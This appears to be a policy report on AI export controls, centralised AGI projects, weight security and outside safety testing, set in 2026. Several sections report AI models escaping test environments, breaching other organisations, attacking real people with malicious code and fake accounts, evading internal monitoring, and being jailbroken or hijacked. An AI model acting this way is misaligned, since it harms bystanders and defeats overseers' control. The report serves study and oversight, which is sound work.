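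Chinese chipmakers also lack the best manufacturing equipment. McGuire calls the controls on that equipment the foundation of the whole policy, because five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of it. Banning chip sales to China while selling it the machines that make chips would give Chinese factories both customers and the equipment to supply them. McGuire said in 2026 that the Trump administration had not updated the equipment controls, which the Biden administration had updated regularly.

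China's restrictions on H200 imports show that its government will accept a chip shortage now to build its own industry. The controls probably strengthened its resolve, but Xi had set that goal years before they began. This evidence doesn't isolate the controls' effect on Chinese innovation, which would require comparing similar companies with and without access to American chips. The evidence from 2026 best fits the view that the controls slow Chinese developers now and give them a stronger reason to replace American suppliers later.

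### How Chinese models do on safety tests

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used published methods of bypassing refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop attacks on software without stating a harmful purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

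The model did better on hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of the published attacks CAISI tried succeeded. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system kept improving, though not as long as the American closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards, by contrast, never stopped it from attempting offensive cyber work in the joint British and American evaluation.

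CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their makers' filters switched on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add for its customers. The comparison is a fair measure of the danger of misuse, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters or retrain it to stop refusing, but it is a poor measure of how much effort Z.ai put into safety.

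These tests also provide little evidence about alignment, because how a model responds to hacking requests does not determine whether it will pursue the wrong goal when it works alone or resist its operators. Chinese researchers have begun to study loss of control directly. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of losing control were already present and measurable.

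### What Chinese developers and regulators have changed

Until recently, Chinese developers published very little about safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31.

Several Chinese companies changed their safety practices in autumn 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of the most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese company. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. These steps resemble what American developers do, but none of the companies announced what share of its compute or staff it devotes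 to safety, so they cannot be compared with Anthropic's 6 per cent.

The government has moved in the same direction. In September it published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which now explicitly includes the risk of losing control of AI. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Thorbecke suggests that the Communist Party has its own reason to take loss of control seriously, because AI that nobody controls could weaken the party's hold on power. The framework gives companies a reason to prepare, though it doesn't show how strictly officials will enforce it.

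### Whether the controls affect safety work

None of these evaluations, announcements or news reports ties the quality of a Chinese developer's safety work to its supply of chips. Thorbecke attributes the recent improvement to the debate about AI risk abroad and growing pressure at home. The timing doesn't support a simple link to the controls either. Moonshot's upgraded model with limited hacking ability came out before the rule on remote access, in October (孙, 2026, *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model*). The long period with few safety reports began in 2021, before the first chip controls.

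Commercial pressure could explain weak safety work even if export policy had no effect. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and by July 2026 investors valued it at $65 billion, about 620 times that revenue. A company in that position has to release impressive models quickly whether or not it is short of chips. Moonshot plans to go public in early 2027, which might make it hurry or make it more careful to avoid scandals.

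The controls could still affect safety indirectly, possibly through distillation. If a lack of chips drives developers to copy American models, their own models may gain dangerous abilities without the original safeguards. Anthropic considers this likely. The tests of GLM-5.2 support it only partly, since the model refuses openly malicious requests but helps with attacks that aren't labelled as attacks. CAISI also didn't examine which of the model's abilities came from distillation.

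By limiting computing power, export controls may also encourage companies to release model weights, though they don't force them to. A company that can't serve all its customers has more reason to publish the weights and let others run the model. Moonshot scheduled the release of K3's weights for the same month in which it ran out of computing power, but it had already released an open-weight model, which CAISI evaluated, in November 2025. Alibaba faces the same controls and has kept the most powerful version of its latest model closed.

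A developer with fewer chips might cut safety experiments before it cuts training, as some of the models of competition predict. It could also end up testing more, because a company that releases one major model a year instead of two has twice as long to test it. The rule on remote access offers a way to find out, because Moonshot relied heavily on chips abroad and other Chinese developers presumably relied on them less. If Moonshot publishes fewer safety tests or hurries them more after February 2027 while the others carry on as before, that would be the first real evidence that the controls weaken safety work. The evidence would be more convincing if the companies also disclosed how they divide their compute. The comparison will be imperfect because American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, and either change could cause a delay.

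## One AI project or several

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations. Two years later, the most capable American models still come from competing private companies.

Security concerns can lead even a government that doesn't want a race towards a single project, because one project is easier to guard than five. The government might not have to nationalise any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to accept defence contracts and control the supply of essential materials. If the government reserved enough chips for its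 own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers might dispute whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

### Racing at home and with China

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. A single project would end the commercial rivalry between Western companies. This looks like a large benefit because, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting resources among more firms favours speed over safety.

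Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller safety benefit from a single project. Teams inside it could still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also leads companies to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. But the events of 2026 make regulation look less dependable than they assume, since the White House accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development and Amodei's law is still a proposal.

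The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling the chips of several companies would speed up American research, and a country with a longer lead has less need to hurry. If three equal companies merged, and research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the merged project would work 1.7 times as fast as each company did alone. In a year, it would do almost 21 months' worth of work at the old pace. If the United States started six months ahead and China's pace didn't change, the lead would grow to about 15 months.

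China might merge its own developers in response, though. If its research sped up by the same factor, the American merger would have shortened the lead from six months to three and a half, because China would have the same amount of work to catch up on but would do it faster.

Hadshar and Davidson give other reasons for doubt. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop and work on safety. That would defeat Amodei's purpose in having a lead, even a long one.

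### Guarding the weights

A thief who wants a frontier model has to break into only one project, so several projects together are less secure than the weakest of them. Suppose each of five projects has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single project with the same defences.

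A single project could also have better defences, because it would have more money and closer access to the government's security services. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to keep out a determined state without government help.

But a single project would be a more tempting target, and rivals might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. In the example, it would be less secure than the five companies if its chance of theft rose above 41 per cent. The government could also protect all five companies, or require them to protect themselves. If that cut each company's chance of theft to 3 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 14 per cent, close to the figure for the single project. The example also treats every theft as equally serious, although a thief would gain much less by stealing from a company that is a year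 behind.

The security argument therefore depends on whether a government can protect several companies about as well as one. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why it couldn't, but they say they aren't security experts and list this among the main ways they could be wrong. They also think centralisation would do more to keep weights from criminals and smaller states than from China, which has great resources and would be more motivated to steal from a project built to beat it. Security is therefore a better argument for merging projects to prevent misuse than for merging them to preserve a lead over China.

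### Concentrating power

A single project would have far more power than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders could restrain it. Rival companies employ people who can recognise malpractice in an AI project and who gain from exposing it. Competition also forces companies to sell their best models, because a company that withheld its best model would lose customers. A project without competitors could keep its strongest systems for itself and leave everyone else with weaker ones.

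A single project would also work more closely with the government, so the same few people could control both the state and the most capable AI. Hadshar and Davidson worry that this would make a coup easier. If there were several projects, a president would need the cooperation of several chief executives, some of whom might refuse. One way to stage a coup would be to train a secret loyalty into the AI, so that it appeared to serve the public but obeyed one person when it mattered. With only one project, fewer independent experts would be able to detect that loyalty.

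The government could guard against this by letting many companies sell access to the project's models, forbidding the project to lobby or buy media companies, and requiring it to publish what its systems can do. But a company sells its products because it would otherwise go bankrupt, whereas the managers of a single project would sell access only because of a policy that somebody could reverse. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would stop a project from ignoring such safeguards once it was powerful enough.

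For this reason, they tentatively judge that centralisation would do more harm than good. They expect a large risk from concentrated power and modest benefits, partly because they think China would respond by speeding up its own AI development. They are much more confident that the answer is unclear, and they warn against being sure that centralisation would be good.

Someone more worried about misaligned AI than Hadshar and Davidson could accept all their points about power and still disagree. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter but add four percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If the takeover risk starts at 8 per cent, the merger removes two points of risk and adds four. If it starts at 75 per cent, the figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project, the merger removes almost 19. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misalignment below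 10 per cent, lower than many people who study it do, and they haven't modelled this trade-off.

But this reply only works if centralisation reduces the takeover risk. If China's response sped up the overall race, a merger could raise that risk, and the people most worried about misalignment would have the most reason to oppose the merger.

Some supporters of centralisation say the debate is pointless because training will become too expensive for more than one project. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI would bring in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments can also get closely involved without owning anything, as they do when they buy weapons from private contractors.

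### Centralising only the first stage of training

A government could also centralise only part of the work. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that does only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models close to the frontier with several private companies, which would train them further for particular uses (fine-tuning) and sell access to the public.

If a single project trained the largest models and shared them with companies to sell, domestic competition over the largest training runs would end, but customers would still have a choice of sellers. Whether this would also protect the weights depends on how the models are shared. If each company received a copy, thieves would again have several targets. If the companies fine-tuned the models on the project's own servers, the weights could stay in one place, but the project could cut off any company's access at will.

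Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves, so the central project's earlier tests wouldn't cover the finished product. The companies could still race during fine-tuning. A secret loyalty planted during pre-training might survive in every product built on the model, so independent checks on the central project are more important than they might seem when there are many sellers.

The reverse arrangement would keep several projects but require each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. A government would then control the most dangerous step without owning the resulting model. Hadshar and Davidson also consider forcing the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips) of its best model. That would limit how far any company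 could get ahead, but it would put more copies of powerful models into circulation. They think having a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

### Seven safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a government-run project less dangerous if one is created, without taking a position on whether it should be. Her recommendations draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper doesn't report how many experts were interviewed, who they were, what they were asked or how often they agreed. The seven features she recommends are therefore best read as a reasoned design, with precedents from other dangerous industries, rather than as a measure of expert opinion.

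| Feature | What it would do | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Make technical staff report regularly, after large increases in compute, and whenever a model shows a listed ability; protect people who dissent | Leaders learn about a dangerous model too late |
| Pause protocols | Let junior staff stop a training run, and require evidence of safety before it resumes | People lose control of a model during training or early internal use |
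| Board oversight | Give civilian technical experts legal power to block training or internal use | Leaders accept too much risk in order to win |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team test the safety methods and another estimate the chance of catastrophe | Safety measures only appear to work, or managers play down the risk |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and prepare for crises | The project races an imaginary rival, provokes a war, or suffers a theft or coup |
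| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with a treaty | Countries want to slow down but can't trust each other |
| Automated research plan | Limit how much authority AI researchers have and how far they may speed up the work | AI research outruns human supervision |

Several of these features would work together in an emergency. Suppose an engineer notices that a model in training is trying to break out of its test environment. She tells a designated colleague, who stops the run without anyone else's permission. That colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the engineer explains her decision to the audit and risk teams. If they find it credible, the board and a senior official hear about it within several more hours. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people.

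To restart training, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. The American nuclear regulator similarly requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The board would also need a safety case before and after pre-training, before the project used a model internally, and before the project gave the model access to more systems. Each approval would require more than a simple majority.

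Unlike a company, a government project could set one threshold for stopping without fearing that a less careful American competitor would overtake it, though it would still fear China. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the body that tracks Chinese progress to be separate from the people building AGI, who could use an exaggerated threat to justify going faster. Several scientists on the Manhattan Project later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious.

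The plan's features protect better against loss of control than against a seizure of power. The plan prepares for a possible coup inside the project, but Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider problem of concentrated power out of scope. The president could stop a training run, but would probably also nominate the board, as at the nuclear agencies it is modeled on. For the board to be effective, Congress would have to give it binding authority and the project's leaders would have to obey it. The plan therefore doesn't resolve Hadshar and Davidson's main worry.

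The plan also conflicts with the Commission's stated reason for wanting a project. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause, which would delay AGI. A government that created a project in order to race would have a strong incentive to drop the plan's most important features.

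### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 suggests how an American government might treat safety objections to its own use of AI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. The order also records Amodei's argument that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that the law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance.

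The limits existed only in the contract. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic couldn't see what people asked it, change it or switch it off. Even so, on 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Hastings-Woodhouse had identified that Act as a possible route to a single project.

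Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract the same day. Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026) says the contract allows all lawful uses, though supposedly with the same two restrictions. Amodei reportedly told his staff that the contract's protections were "safety theater".

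The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect, so its case rested on the claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin doubted that claim because a Pentagon official wrote to Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

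In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law wasn't meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to do so.

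Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges at the May hearing suggested AI's unpredictability helped to justify the label. But OpenAI's models are unpredictable too. Anthropic differed in the limits it insisted on and in its public criticism, so the ruling gives other developers a reason to avoid insisting on similar limits or making similar criticism.

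Thayer (2026), supporting the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, reasonably objects to a company keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that the armed forces depend on. Voters can't remove the head of Anthropic as they can a president. This is a stronger argument for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help with, than for punishing a company that declines the work.

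The case supports Hadshar and Davidson's worry about power, but it also shows that having several competing developers can do little to preserve a limit on use, since the Pentagon found another supplier within hours. Competition did more to protect the company that objected. Anthropic still had private customers and could go to court, where the government had to produce the four-page memo containing its whole justification. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a kind of outside scrutiny that a single project would lose.

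A state-run project would have no separate company that could refuse a contract or sue the government. An engineer who thought a model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons could use the dissent channel, but Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge only technical safety and leave strategic uses to others. Amodei's objection involved both, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that they can't always be separated. Judges might not help much either. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, saying it wouldn't lightly override the Pentagon during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

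The dispute is much weaker evidence about how a state would build AI. It concerned the use of a finished model, so it doesn't show whether officials would skip tests or ignore a warning that they were about to lose control. They might take such a warning more seriously than a supplier's conditions, since commanders don't want weapons they can't control. The dispute also involved only one administration and one company that it disliked. Congress could write Anthropic's two limits into law, which would then bind a state-run project as well as private suppliers.

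## How security and secrecy affect alignment research

AI companies guard their models' weights, and sometimes also hide what their newest model can do and how it misbehaves. Guarding the weights slows alignment research somewhat, but hiding a model's abilities and faults does more damage because outside researchers can't study problems they don't know about.

### Why developers guard the weights

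If a trailing country steals the leading model's weights and has enough chips to run it, the leader loses its advantage in that model and months it could have spent on safety. The trailing country would still have to learn how to train the next model.

Theft could also give careless people control of a dangerous model. Anthropic gives its Mythos 5 model only to approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A thief could run a copy without Anthropic's filters, retrain it to stop refusing requests and let it work unsupervised, and Anthropic couldn't recall the copy.

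RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
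| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

To reach a higher security level, a company can keep fewer copies of the weights and limit how fast data leaves its servers. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. If only one megabyte a second can leave the servers, a thief needs at least 32 days to copy the model over the network, which gives the security team time to notice.

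In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three, and events in 2026 give little reason to think that the industry has reached level four or five. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment to reach Hugging Face. Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and breached other organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Companies that make such mistakes are unlikely to withstand a thousand state hackers, although this evidence is indirect because containing an AI is a different task from preventing theft.

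### What security and secrecy cost researchers

Tighter security slows a company's own safety staff. An interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside a model, might normally run several hour-long experiments a day. If she has to work on an isolated machine and wait a day for approval of each code change, she will run only one a day. Capability researchers face the same delays, but a company in a hurry may make exceptions for them first.

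Outside researchers lose more because, without the weights, they can't trace a model's internal activity or retrain it to find out whether it has learned to hide an ability. They have to guess at the causes of its answers. They can study open-weight models instead, but the best Chinese ones lag behind the leading American models, and new dangers may appear first in the most capable models.

Secrecy also makes a developer's claims harder to check. If a company reports that its model almost never deceives people, an outsider checking that claim needs to know how the company tested the model and which results it left out. People inside the company who know this may own shares that would lose value if they reported a problem.

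Secrecy also slows the spread of safety methods. A company that finds a better way to detect deception by AI models might keep it private because the details would reveal how the company trains its models. Its competitors would then continue using a worse method, even though a catastrophe at any of them could harm everyone.

Companies have a reason to hesitate before publishing safety research. It can make AI more useful as well as safer, so publishing it can speed up the whole field. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from safety research and helped make chatbots a commercial success.

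### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for months while using it to automate its own research. During that time, only a few dozen people would be responsible for making the AI trustworthy and for judging whether it was. Company leaders, and perhaps a few officials, would decide which of this group's warnings to take seriously.

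Kokotajlo thinks a small group working on alignment in secret is likely to miss something. Its members would be working quickly, with similar training and assumptions, on a problem that nobody has solved. Thousands of outside scientists might notice a flaw in their reasoning or suggest a better test, but they wouldn't know that the AI existed. The secrecy would also let the same few people gain enormous power before the public could object, so he calls it unethical as well as unsafe.

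He proposes a compromise in which companies keep guarding the weights but tell the public what their most capable systems can do, and publish their safety cases so that outside experts can criticise them. Companies wouldn't have to release anything that a thief could run.

The main objection to disclosure is that rivals also learn of the breakthrough. If an American company announced that its AI could do the work of its whole research staff, the Chinese government might start the crash programme it has so far avoided. Supporters of disclosure can reply that at security level two or three, Chinese spies would probably learn of the breakthrough anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep it from the public and independent scientists. This reply weakens as security improves. The models of competition also support disclosure, because in them hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain and full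 publication removes the head start that companies race for.

The dispute therefore depends partly on how much outsiders would find. OpenAI's failure to notice its models' shared message board until after the Hugging Face break-in supports Kokotajlo's claim that a capable team can overlook something important. But it doesn't show that outsiders would have found the message board by reading a published safety case, since the company could hardly have described what it hadn't noticed. Some faults will be found only if outsiders can examine the system themselves.

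### The June 2026 licence order

In June 2026, with little warning, the US government restricted the use of two finished models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both were versions of the same underlying model, released on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block help with hacking.

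Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. It set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

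On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat that it didn't describe.

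According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either version, in any country. The requirement covered citizens of close allies and Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

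The order applied export law more broadly than before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the government had previously controlled weights and source code, but never an AI model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also advised companies that using software over the internet wasn't an export if the user didn't receive the technology or source code. One of the two rules the letter cited is meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

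The reported trigger looks minor. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

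A person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. The order may also have had another motive. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and could distil it. That would justify a stronger response, but not obviously one that cut off British government testers.

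A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Whether the order made the models safer

Before the order was lifted, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

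This improved the safeguards against one technique, which gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems. If defenders switch to a weaker model while attackers find another way in, the classifier could leave some systems less secure.

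Anthropic's other promises may matter more. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it has promised to give the government earlier access to the model and its safeguards. It will also quickly report serious ways around those safeguards, monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock, and supply computing power for government testing. The company had been working with government testers for nearly two years, so some of this might have happened without the order.

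It is also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to help companies and governments judge how serious a new technique is. Officials had no such scale on 12 June. It would rate a technique by how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low for added ability, even if it was easy to use.

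Meanwhile, the order interrupted work on a more serious weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had helped examine Fable's safeguards before the launch. Within hours of getting access, two of its researchers found a way to make Fable 5 give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes make it carry out several malicious steps in a row. One of them, Xander Davies, described this on 9 June as substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, unlike Amazon's much narrower technique.

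In The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control*, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out that the British testers couldn't help Anthropic fix such weaknesses while the ban lasted. Britain reportedly asked Washington for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

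The ban also kept the models from Anthropic's foreign staff, whatever they were working on. In *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post he describes as low-confidence, Arel (2026) cites an estimate that Mythos made the company's research 1.55 times as fast. Someone who lost that whole speedup for the 14 days until the exemption would have done about nine days' work at the faster pace. The real loss was probably smaller, because Opus 4.8 was still available.

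The 14-day wait that Anthropic promised in November applies only to capabilities research, so safety researchers can use a new model immediately. The June order held back foreign researchers in both safety and capabilities, so it slowed the company without giving safety work any advantage.

The order therefore both improved safeguards and interrupted safety work. The improvement to the model itself was small, and the government could probably have obtained it by asking for a new classifier and setting a deadline. The interruption was short, but a better process could have produced the same fix without it, as Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. He proposes an agency, created by law, that would check claims like Amazon's and choose a remedy in proportion to the danger. He also wants allies to recognise each other's security reviews.

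Controls on who may use a finished model also do not address incidents that start inside the company developing it. The Hugging Face break-in began inside OpenAI's own test environment, so a licence requirement for foreign customers would not have prevented it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus on the terms of public release and give too little attention to how companies deploy and contain their models.

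### Testers outside the United States

AISI had access to Mythos 5 again by July, and its work soon showed that outside testing is valuable, but that each outside organisation testing a dangerous model adds another place where something can go wrong. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attack did no harm, but AISI had to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its tests.

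*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out why the model had acted this way. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

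This finding concerns alignment as well as hacking. Developers often dismiss bad behaviour in a test if the model seems to believe that nothing in the test is real. The study recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, because a model's stated belief may be a poor explanation of what it does. Anthropic analysed the incident itself, but an outside institute can compare models from several companies, as long as it keeps its access to them, and it has less to lose by publishing an embarrassing result.

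That access then shrank. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, although comparable American organisations got to test it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a Financial Times report that this was the first time a major model had been withheld from the institute before launch. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that OpenAI wouldn't give the institute its new models either. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier.

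It isn't clear that the June order caused this. The controls had ended two months earlier, and Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist in line with the Trump administration. A company that had lost its best product for 18 days because foreigners could use it would have reason to be cautious about foreign testers, even if the law no longer required it. Concern about the July incident could also explain the decision. Whatever the reason, British testers lost the chance to find problems in Mythos 5.1 before its release.

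Woodward and Rogoyski see a parallel in satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. If allies respond to the June order by trying to train their own frontier models, there could be more developers in the race and more sets of weights to protect.

### Evaluators inside the companies

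Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, are also a way to combine secrecy with scrutiny. They can publish conclusions about confidential evidence while the weights stay on the company's servers. This is close to Kokotajlo's compromise, except that a few evaluators, rather than the whole scientific community, read the full evidence.

METR has tried this at two companies. At OpenAI, a METR researcher and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when they began testing, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error.

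Customers using the finished product couldn't have found such gaps. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) says the company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR could publish its overall findings without giving an agent or an attacker instructions for exploiting the gaps.

Anthropic let METR read the internal evidence on how fast the company was progressing, but redacted most of the key parts from the published report. Anthropic's fear of helping rivals is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could also show them how to do it. But because of the redactions, other scientists can't check METR's reasoning on the most important points and have to trust its judgement.

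The redactions would matter less if a second organisation could read the same evidence and say publicly whether it agreed. Anthropic could also release the evidence later, once its rivals had caught up and could no longer benefit from it. Either would be a check on METR as well as on Anthropic. METR has already shown some independence by publicly disputing part of Anthropic's August risk report.

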